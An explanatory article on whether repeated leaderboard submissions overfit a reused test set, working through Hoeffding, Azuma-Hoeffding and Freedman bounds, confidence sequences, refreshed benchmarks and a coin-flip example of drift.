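# Can repeated leaderboard submissions overfit a held-out test set? Martingale concentration bounds and adaptive test-set reuse

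## What a test score estimates, and what changes when developers respond to it

A held-out test set is a collection of examples with known answers that developers keep out of a machine-learning model's training so that they can measure how well the model handles material it has not learned from. A benchmark is a test set and scoring rule that many developers share, and a leaderboard publicly ranks their scores. Developers usually submit a model, look at the result, change something and submit again, and the same examples are used to score every version. This practice is called adaptive test-set reuse. It may lead models to fit the particular examples in the test set, so that scores rise while performance on other examples does not improve.

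The tools for this problem are concentration inequalities, which limit how far an average of random quantities is likely to be from its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality applies when the developer chose the model before looking at the test set. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality extends it to martingales, in which each step may depend on everything before it but is zero on average given that past. It therefore looks like a natural fit for a leaderboard.

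The usual example is Kaggle, a company that has organized hundreds of prediction competitions since 2010. Competitors receive a training set with answers and a test set without them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a submission as a list of predicted answers, one for each test example, so Kaggle need not know anything about the model that produced it. Kaggle divides the test set into two parts, usually at random according to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*. Scores on the public part appear on a leaderboard throughout the contest. The private part is used only at the end, to decide the final ranking. The Netflix Prize, which ran for nearly three years from 2006, had the same design. Netflix kept about three million movie ratings secret, computed the running leaderboard from half of them and picked the winner with the other half. The contest drew 44,014 submissions from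 5,169 teams, according to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook chapter *Datasets*.

### Test score, population score and gap

In an example from *Methodology*, a set of lecture slides by Sheldon (2014), the US Postal Service uses a program to tell handwritten 4s from 9s, pays a dollar for every mistake, and must decide how much to budget for next year. The program's record on a few thousand old envelopes is useful only as an estimate of its record on envelopes that haven't been mailed yet.

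Three terms keep the two records apart. A model's *test score* is its accuracy on the n examples of the test set. Its *population score* is the accuracy it would have on unlimited new examples from the same source. The *gap* is the test score minus the population score, so a positive gap means that the test score overstates how good the model is. (Theorists, Blum and Hardt among them, often count errors instead of correct answers. Accuracy is one minus the error rate, so the gap changes sign and keeps its size.)

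A benchmark might have 10,000 questions with two possible answers each. The standard test set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers long used to compare methods, has the same number of examples. Someone who guesses at random has a population score of 50%, but will almost never get exactly 5,000 questions right.

### Models chosen in advance

For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the gap, in either direction, is larger than some margin ε:

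P(|gap| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

The inequality requires that the organizer drew the test examples independently of one another from the source, and that the developer settled on the model independently of that draw. Each question then works like a toss of the same biased coin, with the population score as the chance of a correct answer, and the test score is the average of n tosses. The inequality requires nothing else of the model, so it applies equally to a neural network with a trillion parameters and a list of guesses.

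Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin for 95% confidence. With n = 10,000, the margin is √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. A model that scores 80% on the test therefore has, with 95% confidence, a population score between roughly 78.6% and 81.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The margin is a little wider than necessary because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible accuracy. The normal approximation gives a margin of about one percentage point for a model near 50% and less for a very good one.

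Now suppose that there are k models, all chosen in advance, and that the organizer wants every one of the k scores to be right within the same margin. The *union bound* is the tool here: the chance that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Adding up k copies of the single-model bound gives

P(some |gap| > ε) ≤ 2k·exp(−2nε²)

For k = 1,000 the margin becomes √(ln 40,000 / 20,000), or about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for one model and about 3.0 for a million. The margin depends on the number of models only through its logarithm. *Leaderboards* (So, 2017) sets the same calculation as an exercise to show that the number of test examples need only grow in proportion to log k to keep the margin fixed. A benchmark could therefore evaluate very many models reliably without a much larger test set, if developers chose all the models before seeing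 any scores.

### What an adaptive submission breaks

*Dataset splitting*, a page of University of Cambridge course notes, describes a student whose method scores 64% on 100 test items, against 68% for an existing method. The disappointed student then thinks of a setting to change, so whatever the student tests next depends partly on the first result. The four-point deficit may have been noise, because Hoeffding's margin for a single model on 100 items is 13.6 points.

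An *adaptive submission* is a model chosen in the light of scores that earlier submissions received on the same test set. Blum and Hardt write this as a function. Let f_t be the t-th model and s_t the score that the leaderboard published for it. Then

f_t = A(f_1, s_1, …, f_(t−1), s_(t−1))

where A is whatever procedure turns the record so far into the next model. A may be a person, a team or an automated search, and it need not involve any intention to game the test. The full record of submissions and published answers is the *transcript*.

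Blum and Hardt state the bound for k models on the condition that the models are "fixed independently of the sample". The model f_t does not meet this condition. The scores s_1 to s_(t−1) depend on the test examples, and the developer used those scores to choose f_t, so f_t also depends on the test examples, even though the developer has never seen an answer.

Two submissions are enough to make later ones depend on the test set. Suppose a competitor submits random guesses for the 10,000 questions and scores 50.12%. The competitor then resubmits the same list with only the answer to question 17 switched, and the score rises to 50.13%. The competitor now knows the answer to question 17, and would also have known it if the score had dropped to 50.11%. Any later submission that keeps the correct answer is certain to get question 17 right, whereas a guesser chosen in advance would have had an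 even chance. The competitor is still guessing on new questions, so the population score has not changed, even though the test score has risen by 0.01 percentage points.

The union bound over 1,000 submissions holds only if the 1,000 models could have been listed before the test set was drawn. Adaptive submissions can't be listed in advance, because each model can depend on earlier scores. An exact score on 10,000 questions can take 10,001 values, so the second model may be any of 10,001 different models, depending on which examples the organizer drew. The third may be any of about 10,001², and so on. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes this as the traditional view of the problem, in which the analyst has to account for every procedure they would have run had the data been different. In the running example, a union bound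 over all the models that could have appeared by the thousandth submission gives a margin of about 68 points, which guarantees nothing, since a guesser's score cannot be off by more than 50 points.

An adaptive submission may still have a tiny gap, as when a developer sees that a bigger network scored better and trains one bigger still. But the argument that a fixed model's test score is an unbiased estimate with a known margin of error doesn't apply to adaptive submissions. Showing that their gaps are small requires a different theorem or a measurement.

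### Faults that look like adaptive overfitting

*Adaptive overfitting* is a gap that developers produce by repeatedly responding to a test set's scores, without seeing its answers. Several other faults inflate benchmark scores, and people often confuse them.

The effect most similar to adaptive overfitting is *selection bias*, the upward bias in the best of several noisy scores, which occurs even without adaptation. If 1,000 people each send random guesses to the 10,000-question benchmark without looking at any scores, the results have a standard deviation of half a point around 50%, and the best will be near 51.6%. The winner's true accuracy is still 50%, so the gap is about 1.6 points. Fleuret's *Proper evaluation protocols* shows the same effect with real training runs. He ran identical code 100 times and got accuracies from 98.7% to 99.18%, with the best run making nearly a fifth fewer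 errors than the median one. A researcher who reports only that run misleads the reader. For fixed models, the union bound limits selection bias because it holds for all k scores at once, including the highest. In the guessing example it allows a gap of 2.3 points, more than the expected 1.6. No such bound is readily available for adaptive overfitting.

*Contamination* means that test questions or answers have entered a model's training data. Like adaptive overfitting, it produces a positive gap, but it can affect even the first submission, before developers have a score to respond to. Models trained on large web crawls are especially exposed. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) treats the retirement as the most visible instance of a wider problem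 that includes contamination and wrong reference answers. Hiding the test set from developers protects against contamination but does little against adaptive overfitting, which occurs through the scores alone.

*Distribution shift* means that new data differ from the old. In the data used to build MNIST, US Census Bureau employees wrote the digits in the original training set, and high-school students wrote those in the original test set. A program that reads the employees' digits accurately may misread the students', even if nobody has ever reused a test set. The definition of the population score therefore specifies new examples *from the same source*. A drop in accuracy on data collected later combines the gap with the effect of whatever changed between the collections, and its size does not show how much each contributed. Kaggle's random split avoids this problem because the public and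 private parts come from the same source, so a systematic difference between the two scores must have another cause.

Finally, a test may measure the wrong thing. *Datasets* retells an old and probably apocryphal story about a program that learned to tell Russian tanks from American ones with high accuracy. But the pictures of Russian tanks came from a cloudy day and those of American tanks from a sunny one, so the program was detecting the weather. If the test photographs came from the same two days, the gap was zero, and more photographs from those days would have confirmed the score. A bound on the gap doesn't solve this problem, because the population score also measures how well the program detects the weather.

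### Where the question came from

In their 1973 textbook *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis*, Duda and Hart warned that developers may refine a classifier many times by repeatedly testing it on the same data, which they called "training on the testing data". The standard remedy is to use the test set once. In *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman advise keeping it in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, because repeatedly using it to pick the best model will make that model look better than it is, "sometimes substantially".

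In practice, developers reuse test sets. *Datasets* estimates that popular ones often see tens of thousands of evaluations, partly because fresh data is expensive. A developer who wants fresh data for every version must either collect more or split the existing data. Splitting 10,000 questions among 1,000 submissions leaves ten questions each, which gives any single submission's score a Hoeffding margin of 43 points.

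Statisticians long had remedies for special cases, such as choosing variables and then fitting a model to them, but no general account of an analyst who keeps going back to the same data. Two papers circulating in 2014 supplied one. Dwork and colleagues asked how many averages an analyst can estimate accurately from one sample when each question may depend on earlier answers. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) models the analyst as an algorithm that reads the earlier questions and answers and produces the next question. It names data science competitions, where hundreds of people test against one data set, as an extreme example. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) credits these two papers with formalizing the problem. Blum and Hardt applied the model to leaderboards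 in February 2015.

Dwork and colleagues thought the harm was already evident on Kaggle, where scores on the reused and unused test sets often diverged, but Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) later compared the two across more than a hundred competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Princeton University Press, October 2026) starts from this mismatch between the theory and the record. According to statistical theory, test sets should be locked away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and the field advanced anyway. Benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", Hardt wrote in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The essay's example is CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, including frogs, trucks and ships. More than 15,000 published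 papers report results on it, not counting all the evaluations each paper's researchers ran before they had a result to report.

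## Azuma-Hoeffding and models scored on fresh examples

The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality can allow for adaptive submissions, which Hoeffding's inequality does not cover because they depend on earlier scores. Wassily Hoeffding proved his inequality for independent quantities in 1963, with some remarks on dependent ones, and Kazuoki Azuma extended it to martingales in 1967. If a leaderboard scores each new model on new questions, the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality applies even when a developer studies every score before submitting again.

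### A fair game with changing stakes

*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) introduces martingales with the example of a gambler who bets on a fair coin. In each round she stakes between zero and one unit, and wins or loses her stake with equal probability. She can choose her stake based on all earlier rounds, for example by giving up after heavy losses, so her results are not independent. But she can't change the odds, so her expected winnings in the next round are zero whatever she stakes.

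The *history* H_t is everything known after round t. Mathematicians represent it by a *filtration*, a sequence of ever-larger bodies of information in which nothing once known drops out. A *martingale difference* is a random quantity whose expected value, given everything seen before it, is zero:

E[X_i | H_(i−1)] = 0

The running total S_t = X_1 + … + X_t is then a *martingale*, and the best forecast of its next value is its present value. The gambler's winnings in a single round are a martingale difference, and her total winnings are a martingale. The history may include more than the results of the game, such as the weather and the other players' bets, and her total is still a martingale if none of this helps her predict the coin.

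### The inequality and its proof

Suppose that X_1, …, X_N are martingale differences and that each X_i lies in an interval of length w_i. The position of the interval may depend on the history, but its length may not. Write W for the sum of the squared lengths, w_1² + … + w_N². Then for every positive r,

P(|S_N| ≥ r) ≤ 2·exp(−2r²/W)

*Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) gives the full proof. The proof works with exp(λS_N) instead of S_N, where λ is a positive number chosen at the end. The exponential turns the sum into a product, so we can handle the steps one at a time.

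It starts from Hoeffding's lemma. If a quantity X has mean zero and lies in an interval of length w, then the expected value of exp(λX) is at most exp(λ²w²/8). The exponential curve bends upwards, so between the ends of the interval it stays below the straight line that joins its two end values. The worst case is therefore a quantity that takes only the two end values, and a short calculation for that case gives the bound. Given the history, X_i has mean zero and lies in an interval of length w_i, so the lemma applies to it as well:

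E[exp(λX_i) | H_(i−1)] ≤ exp(λ²w_i²/8)

For independent quantities, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values. Martingale differences need not be independent, so the proof removes the last factor first. Given the history up to step N−1, the total S_(N−1) is a known number and only X_N is still random. Hence

E[exp(λS_N)] = E[exp(λS_(N−1)) · E[exp(λX_N) | H_(N−1)]] ≤ exp(λ²w_N²/8) · E[exp(λS_(N−1))]

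Doing the same for step N−1, then N−2 and so on down to the first step, gives E[exp(λS_N)] ≤ exp(λ²W/8).

Markov's inequality turns this into a probability. A quantity that is never negative and has mean μ reaches a level a with probability at most μ/a. Since S_N reaches r exactly when exp(λS_N) reaches exp(λr),

P(S_N ≥ r) ≤ exp(λ²W/8 − λr)

This holds for every positive λ, and λ = 4r/W minimizes the right-hand side, giving exp(−2r²/W). The same argument for −S_N covers large negative totals, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2 in front. The proof assumes only that each step has a limited range and has mean zero given the history, so the steps need not be independent.

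Textbooks often state the inequality for differences with absolute value at most c_i. The exponent is then −r²/(2(c_1² + … + c_N²)), a quarter of the exponent for differences that lie in intervals of length c_i. The two versions agree because a difference with absolute value at most c_i lies between −c_i and c_i, an interval of length 2c_i, and squaring that length gives the factor of four.

The choice of version affects the margin for a test score. If a model's population score is 90%, subtracting 0.9 from its result on a question leaves 0.1 for a correct answer and −0.9 for a wrong one. An organizer who doesn't know the population score can bound the size of this difference only by 1, but its two possible values are always exactly 1 apart. For 10,000 questions and 95% confidence, the version based on size gives a margin of 2.7 percentage points, while the version based on intervals gives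 1.36, the same as Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed model.

### A developer who sees every score

An organizer could draw m new questions for every submission. The developer submits f_1, sees its score, builds f_2 in response, and continues for k submissions. The organizer may even release the answers to each set of questions after scoring. Every question is still a *fresh example*, meaning a test example that had no influence on the choice of the model it is used to score.

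Given the history, f_t is fixed, and each question in the t-th batch is a new draw from the source, independent of everything so far. The probability that f_t answers it correctly is therefore the population score of f_t. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, this value minus the population score is a martingale difference that lies in an interval of length 1.

The developer is in the gambler's position. Past scores may help the developer build a model with higher test and population scores, but they don't help make the test score exceed the population score. The *drift* of the next submission is its expected gap given the transcript so far, and it is always zero with fresh examples.

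Azuma-Hoeffding applied to all km questions gives

P(|average gap over the k submissions| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2kmε²)

This is the same as Hoeffding's bound for one fixed model scored on km questions, so adaptivity does not loosen the bound here. With 1,000 submissions and ten fresh questions each, the average gap is within 1.36 percentage points of zero at 95% confidence, however the developer used the scores.

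### The average gap and each gap

The average gap can be small even when individual gaps are large, because a model that scores 30 points too high by chance cancels out one that scores 30 points too low. Developers and leaderboard readers mostly care about particular models, especially the one at the top.

Bounding each gap requires a different argument, which doesn't need Azuma's inequality at all. Given the transcript, f_t is a fixed model and its m questions are independent draws, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a gap above ε to 2·exp(−2mε²). Because this is true for every possible transcript, it is true overall. The union bound over the k submissions then gives

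P(some |gap| > ε) ≤ 2k·exp(−2mε²)

The sum has k terms, one for each submission the developer makes. It doesn't need terms for models the developer might have submitted if earlier scores had been different, because the bound for step t holds for whichever model the developer submits at that step.

Each score is now based on m questions instead of km, so using fresh examples takes many more questions to reach the same precision. If the organizer splits 10,000 questions among 1,000 submissions, each gets ten, and the margin that holds for all of them at once is √(ln 40,000 / 20), or about 73 points. This margin is too wide to be useful, mainly because scores on ten questions vary so much by chance, and less because the inequality is loose. Someone who guesses on ten two-choice questions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. Among 1,000 guessers, there is a 62% chance that at least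 one gets a perfect score, which is 50 points above a guesser's true accuracy.

The margin for 1,000 models fixed in advance is 2.3 points. To keep every gap within that margin, the organizer needs 10,000 fresh questions per submission, or 10 million in all. Dividing a given stock of questions among k submissions makes the margin √k times as wide as when k models fixed in advance share the whole stock, which is about 32 times as wide for 1,000 submissions.

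### Testing on an example before learning from it

The bound on the average gap is useful when a developer wants to train on the test examples as well as measure with them. *Beating the Hold-Out* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) analyzes a procedure for this called progressive validation. The developer trains a model, tests it on the first test example, adds that example to the training data and retrains, then repeats the process with each remaining example. The share of correct answers estimates the population score of a composite model that picks one of the tested models at random for each prediction, so its population score is the average of theirs.

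This developer sees the full content and answer of each past example, which is far more than a leaderboard would reveal. Blum and colleagues still proved the same Hoeffding bound as for an ordinary test set of that size, because each model depends on the earlier test examples but not on the one that scores it. They also showed that the variance of the estimate is no greater than if the developer had tested the composite model on a separate new test set of the same size.

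Progressive validation produced much more accurate models in their experiment because it left more data for training. One of 1,000 yes-or-no features determined the correct answer, and the learning program eliminated features that disagreed with the data. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong features, so the program's accuracy stays near 50% until it has seen roughly ten examples and then rises quickly. A developer who sets aside ten examples purely for testing may have too few left to reach that point.

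Online learning algorithms work in the same order. They receive examples one at a time, predict each answer before learning it, and then update. *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (conference 2001, journal 2004), uses Azuma-Hoeffding to turn the record of such a run into a guarantee about new data. In terms of accuracy, its first lemma limits how far the average population score of the models in the run can fall below the share of correct predictions. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the limit is 2.4 points. The paper uses the size-based version of the inequality, and the interval-based version would halve this limit.

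A guarantee about the average error of 10,000 models is hard to use if the developer wants only one. When the loss is convex, as squared error is, averaging the models' predictions gives a single model that does at least as well as the models do on average. The loss is not convex when answers are counted as right or wrong, so Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues instead select one model from the run. They score each model by its error on the examples that came after it, add a penalty that grows as fewer examples remain, and choose the model with the lowest total. A late example therefore helps score thousands of models, which is valid because the algorithm produced all of them before seeing that example, and a union bound accounts for choosing among them. Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile (2005) later proved a sharper guarantee for models selected from such a run in *Improved risk tail bounds for on-line algorithms*.

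The same example can therefore be used to score any number of models and still count as fresh, if it had no influence on how developers chose those models.

### Bounds that use the variance

Azuma-Hoeffding takes account only of the range of each step, and so gives the same margin for a model that is right half the time and one that is almost always right. But the second model's test score varies much less. David Freedman's inequality of 1975 uses this information. Let V be the sum of the variances of the steps, each computed given the history before it, and suppose that no step exceeds b. In the form that is now usual,

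P(S_N ≥ r and V ≤ v) ≤ exp(−r² / (2v + 2br/3))

A model with a population score of 99% has a variance per question of 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a guesser that scores 50%. On 10,000 questions, Freedman's inequality gives the 99% model a 95% margin of about 0.28 points, compared with 1.36 from Azuma-Hoeffding. For the guesser, Freedman's inequality gives 1.37 points, slightly worse than Azuma-Hoeffding.

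The variance depends on the population score, which the evaluator doesn't know. Empirical Bernstein bounds therefore estimate the variance from the data and widen the margin a little to allow for errors in the estimate. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) gives explicit formulas for results between 0 and 1. The expected value may change from step to step, as it would if a different model answered each question.

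### Stopping at any time

All the bounds so far assume that the number of questions is fixed in advance. An evaluator may instead check the score after every question and stop once the answer seems clear. Ordinary 95% intervals then lead to errors more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance to be misled by random variation, which also influences when the evaluator stops. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, point to companies that compare two versions of a website and monitor the results continuously, but use formulas meant for a fixed sample size.

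The remedy rests on a 1939 result by Jean Ville. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar, can't go into debt, and plays only fair or unfavorable games. Her wealth is then a *supermartingale*, a process whose expected next value is never above its present value. By Ville's inequality, the chance that her wealth *ever* reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. For example, she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however long she plays and however she chooses her stakes. Markov's inequality gives the same bound only for a single time chosen in advance.

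*On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) explains how to turn this into a statement about an unknown average. To test the claim that a model's population score is 70%, an evaluator places imaginary bets on the model's next answer, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the imaginary wealth grows from 1 to 20, the evaluator rejects the claim. The evaluator runs one such game for every possible score, and after each question the scores not yet rejected form a range. The series of ranges is called a *confidence sequence*, and with 95% probability every range in it contains the true value. An ordinary confidence interval gives the 95% guarantee separately for each sample size. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that the two guarantees differ only in whether "for all times" is inside or outside the probability.

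The evaluator can therefore stop for any reason, including a good-looking result. *Time-uniform concentration bounds for iterative algorithms* (Pham, Rinaldo and Sarkar, 2025) adds the case of an unexpected budget cut that ends an experiment early. The range must be wider to allow this. Adapted to right-or-wrong answers, the simplest formula of Howard and colleagues gives a margin of 6.5 points after 1,000 questions and 2.1 points after 10,000, compared with Hoeffding's 4.3 and 1.36. A tighter boundary, which Howard and colleagues compute numerically, stays within twice the width of the usual normal-approximation interval over a very wide range of sample sizes.

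If the model changes during the process, the confidence sequence tracks the average population score of the models used so far, not the population score of the latest one.

### Choosing questions adaptively for one model

*CELEUS* (2026) applies this theory to language models, with a method for estimating one model's score on a large pool of questions when grading is expensive, perhaps because a person has to judge each answer. A smaller model first predicts the grade for every question. The method then selects questions that are likely to be informative, rather than choosing at random, and its choices may depend on the grades so far.

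After each grading, the method estimates the score on the whole pool by adding the real grades it has to the predicted grades for the rest, then correcting for prediction error. The correction is the newly selected question's real grade minus its predicted grade, divided by the probability of selecting that question. If the probability was one in 50, the difference is multiplied by 50 to make up for the times the method would have selected another question. Averaged over the random selection, the correction equals the total prediction error on the ungraded questions. This holds for any selection probabilities that give every ungraded question some chance of selection. The estimate minus the pool score is therefore a martingale difference, and imaginary bets on the estimates produce a confidence sequence.

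The method needed far fewer grades than a standard betting method with random selection. On a pool of 115,700 questions drawn from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, it needed a median of 3,242 grades to reach an interval five points wide, while the standard method needed 8,144. On a pool of 127,600 news items to sort by topic, the figures were 5,840 and 15,336.

*CELEUS* also reports simulations of an earlier adaptive method, Cer-Eval, that lacks this protection. Cer-Eval groups the questions using the same grades it then uses to compute its interval. Its nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those of *CELEUS*.

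The guarantee has two parts, each with half of the permitted 5% error. The betting argument covers the step from the graded questions to the whole pool, even if the evaluator adapts the choice of questions to the model. Hoeffding's inequality covers the step from the pool to new questions from the same source, and it adds about 0.44 points on either side for the MMLU pool. This second part requires a model "fixed before the evaluation pool is drawn". If a developer reads the result, changes the model and evaluates it on the same pool, the method still estimates the new model's pool score correctly, but the Hoeffding correction no longer limits the gap between that score and the model's score on new questions.

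### Refreshed benchmarks and the Everlasting Database

An organizer can use far fewer than 10 million questions by releasing scores in rounds. Developers submit their models by a deadline, the organizer scores all of them on one new set of questions, and nobody sees a score until the round is over. The models in a round are fixed in advance, so they can share the questions. The organizer needs a new set only after developers have had a chance to react to scores, which happens once per round. If 1,000 submissions arrive in ten rounds of 100, ten sets of 10,000 questions keep every gap within 2.3 points.

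| Arrangement for 1,000 submissions | Questions needed | Margin for every score (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| All models fixed in advance, one shared set | 10,000 | 2.3 points |
| Adaptive, ten fresh questions each | 10,000 | 73 points |
| Adaptive, ten rounds with a new set per round | 100,000 | 2.3 points |
| Adaptive, 10,000 fresh questions each | 10 million | 2.3 points |

Developers wait for feedback under this arrangement, and comparisons between rounds become less precise. If two models are both right 80% of the time, their scores on separate sets of 10,000 questions have about a 38% chance of differing by more than half a point. To compare models from different rounds more precisely, the organizer can run the older models on the new questions, which are fresh for them too. The new questions must also come from the same source as the old ones, or distribution shift will distort the comparison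 between rounds.

In *The Everlasting Database*, Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues (2018) proposed a system that answers immediately and buys new data only when it needs to. They doubted that an organizer could enforce limits on submissions, since users can open extra accounts, work in groups or learn from one another's published results. Their system instead charges for every query (a request for one model's score) and spends the proceeds on data.

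The database holds two test sets of equal size and uses the second only to check the first. It scores each submitted model on both. If the two scores differ by no more than half the permitted error, the database returns the score on the first set plus a little random noise. If they differ by more, the model has probably overfitted the first set, so the database retires both sets and buys new ones three times as large. It can then publish the old sets as training data. With high probability, every answer the database ever gives is within the permitted error, whatever the users do.

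The basic fee for the i-th query is proportional to 1/i. A user whose query forces an early replacement also pays any part of the new data's cost that the collected fees don't cover. A user who makes M queries without reacting to any answers will, with high probability, pay a total that grows as log M, while the total for a user who adapts freely grows roughly as √M. Woodworth and colleagues showed that both rates are close to the best possible for a system that keeps all its answers accurate.

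The constants in these guarantees are large, however. With a permitted error of 2.3 points, the fee for the first query would pay for about 181,000 examples, and the total fee for 1,000 non-adaptive queries is guaranteed not to exceed the price of about 1.4 million. An organizer who knew in advance that the models were fixed would need 10,000 examples. For adaptive users, the proof rules out having to replace the sets early during 1,000 queries (with 95% confidence) only if each set has more than a billion examples, over a hundred times as many as it would take to score every submission on fresh ones. These are worst-case figures. The system charges the higher price only when a model's scores on the two sets diverge, so a developer who adapts without overfitting may never pay it.

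## Why the martingale argument fails on a reused test set

Most organizers score every submission on the same test set. The following argument for also applying the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality here is flawed. Each question adds 0 or 1 to a model's count of correct answers, so the steps are bounded. The developer builds each model from the transcript, so anyone who knows the transcript and the developer's method knows the model. A known model answers each question correctly with probability equal to its population score. Each result minus the population score is therefore a martingale difference, and the inequality covers all the results together, however the developer used the scores.

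This conclusion can't be right. Suppose a developer submits the same model 1,000 times to the same 10,000 questions. By the martingale argument, these submissions count as 10 million results, so the average gap is within 0.04 percentage points of zero, at 95% confidence. But the 1,000 scores are identical, so the margin is still the 1.36 points that Hoeffding's inequality gives for one submission.

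The argument assumes that, given the transcript, the next model's chance of answering a test question correctly equals its population score. This need not hold, because the transcript not only determines the model but also contains information about the test questions. Given the transcript, those questions are no longer a random draw from the population. Dwork and colleagues make the same point about averages. A function's expected average on the sample equals its population average if the function is fixed, but need not if the function can depend on the sample. Statisticians already had methods for hypothesis tests that arrive one at a time, but Dwork and colleagues considered them unsuitable for an unrestricted analyst because they rely on each test keeping its properties given the earlier outcomes.

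In *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019) describe the failure in terms of the *posterior*, the distribution of possible test sets given the transcript. Before any submissions, the examples are independent draws from the source. Under the posterior, they are generally not independent, and each may follow a different distribution from a new draw from the source.

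### Three coin flips

A test with three questions is enough to show this failure. The correct answers to these and any new questions are fair coin flips, so every guess has a population score of 50%. A developer first submits heads for all three questions. If the score is above half, the developer resubmits the same guess. Otherwise, the developer submits tails for all three.

| Score of all heads | Probability | Second submission | Its score | Drift |
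|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 1/8 | All tails | 3 of 3 | +50 points |
| 1 of 3 | 3/8 | All tails | 2 of 3 | +16.7 points |
| 2 of 3 | 3/8 | All heads | 2 of 3 | +16.7 points |
| 3 of 3 | 1/8 | All heads | 3 of 3 | +50 points |

The second submission gets a perfect score a quarter of the time and two out of three otherwise, so its expected test score is 75%, which is 25 points above its population score of 50%. The drift is positive after every possible first score.

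Suppose the first score was two out of three. The answers are then heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-heads, each with probability 1/3. Each answer is heads with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. The answers also depend on one another. If the first is tails, the other two must be heads.

The gap disappears if someone flips three new coins after the developer has chosen the second guess and scores it on those. Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, use this comparison to study developers who pick the worked examples in a language model's prompt by looking at how well they perform. They call the new data a "ghost" sample, and show that the difference between the real and ghost scores is limited by how much information about the data went into the choice. For right-or-wrong answers on n examples,

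|expected gap| ≤ √(I/2n)

where I is the mutual information between the data and the record of what the developer chose, measured with natural logarithms. The coin developer chooses between two guesses that are equally likely to win, so I is ln 2, or about 0.69. The bound is 34 points, compared with the actual 25.

### Splitting the gap into drift and surprise

A decomposition named after the mathematician Joseph Doob separates the part of a gap that Azuma-Hoeffding can handle from the part that it can't. Write H_(t−1) for the history before the t-th submission, including the developer's choice of f_t. Then

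gap_t = d_t + m_t, where d_t = E[gap_t | H_(t−1)]

The first term, d_t, is the drift, and the remainder, m_t, is the surprise. The surprise has mean zero given the history because subtracting d_t removes the conditional mean. It is therefore a martingale difference on any test set, reused or not.

Given the history, the population score and the drift are known numbers and the test score lies between 0 and 1, so the surprise lies in an interval of length 1. Azuma-Hoeffding then gives

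P(|average surprise over k submissions| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2kε²)

For 1,000 submissions, the margin is 4.3 points at 95% confidence. This bound doesn't depend on the number of test questions, because the results on individual questions within one score may no longer be independent given the transcript, and could all rise or fall together.

The inequality does not bound the drift. The surprises have mean zero, so the expected gap of any submission, which is its average overfitting, equals its expected drift. More submissions tighten the bound on the average surprise, but they also give the developer more information that they can use to produce drift.

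In the coin example, the first submission's gap is all surprise. The developer can work out the second score before submitting, so that gap is all drift. Other submissions have some of each. Suppose the all-heads submission scores two out of three and the developer then submits heads-heads-tails. The expected score is 55.6%, which is a drift of 5.6 points. The surprise is +44.4 points if the guess is exactly right, which has probability one third, and −22.2 points otherwise.

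Shenfeld and Ligett (2021), in *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity*, give an exact formula for the drift:

drift = Cov(q(X), K(X))

Here X is a new example from the population, and q(X) is 1 if the next model gets it right and 0 if not. K(X) is the probability of X under the posterior divided by its probability in the population. After a first score of two out of three, K is 4/3 for an example whose answer is heads and 2/3 for one whose answer is tails. For a model that always guesses heads, the covariance is (1/2 × 4/3) − 1/2, or 16.7 points, as in the table. Drift is therefore high when a model does well on the kinds of example that, given the transcript, are probably overrepresented in the test set.

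Jung and colleagues split the error similarly, but they condition on the complete transcript, including the published answer whose error they are measuring. The first part is the published answer minus the model's expected test score under the posterior, and the second is that expected score minus the population score. If the leaderboard publishes exact scores, every test set consistent with the transcript gives the model its published score, so the first part is zero and the second is the entire error.

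### Revealing the test set one example at a time

We could also try to repair the argument by revealing the test set one example at a time and updating the expected test score after each, instead of following the sequence of submissions.

The martingale argument works for a model chosen in advance. As we uncover the n test examples one at a time, the expected test score starts at the population score and ends at the actual test score. Each example changes this expectation by an amount that lies in an interval of length 1/n, and the changes are martingale differences. For 10,000 questions, Azuma-Hoeffding again gives a margin of 1.36 points.

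When a developer chooses a model using scores on the whole test set, the process is still a martingale, with an expected change of zero at each step, but it no longer starts at the population score. In the coin example, the expected score of the second submission is 75% before we uncover any answers, which is 25 points above the population score. It is still 75% after one answer. If the second answer matches the first, the expectation rises to 83.3%, and otherwise it falls to 66.7%.

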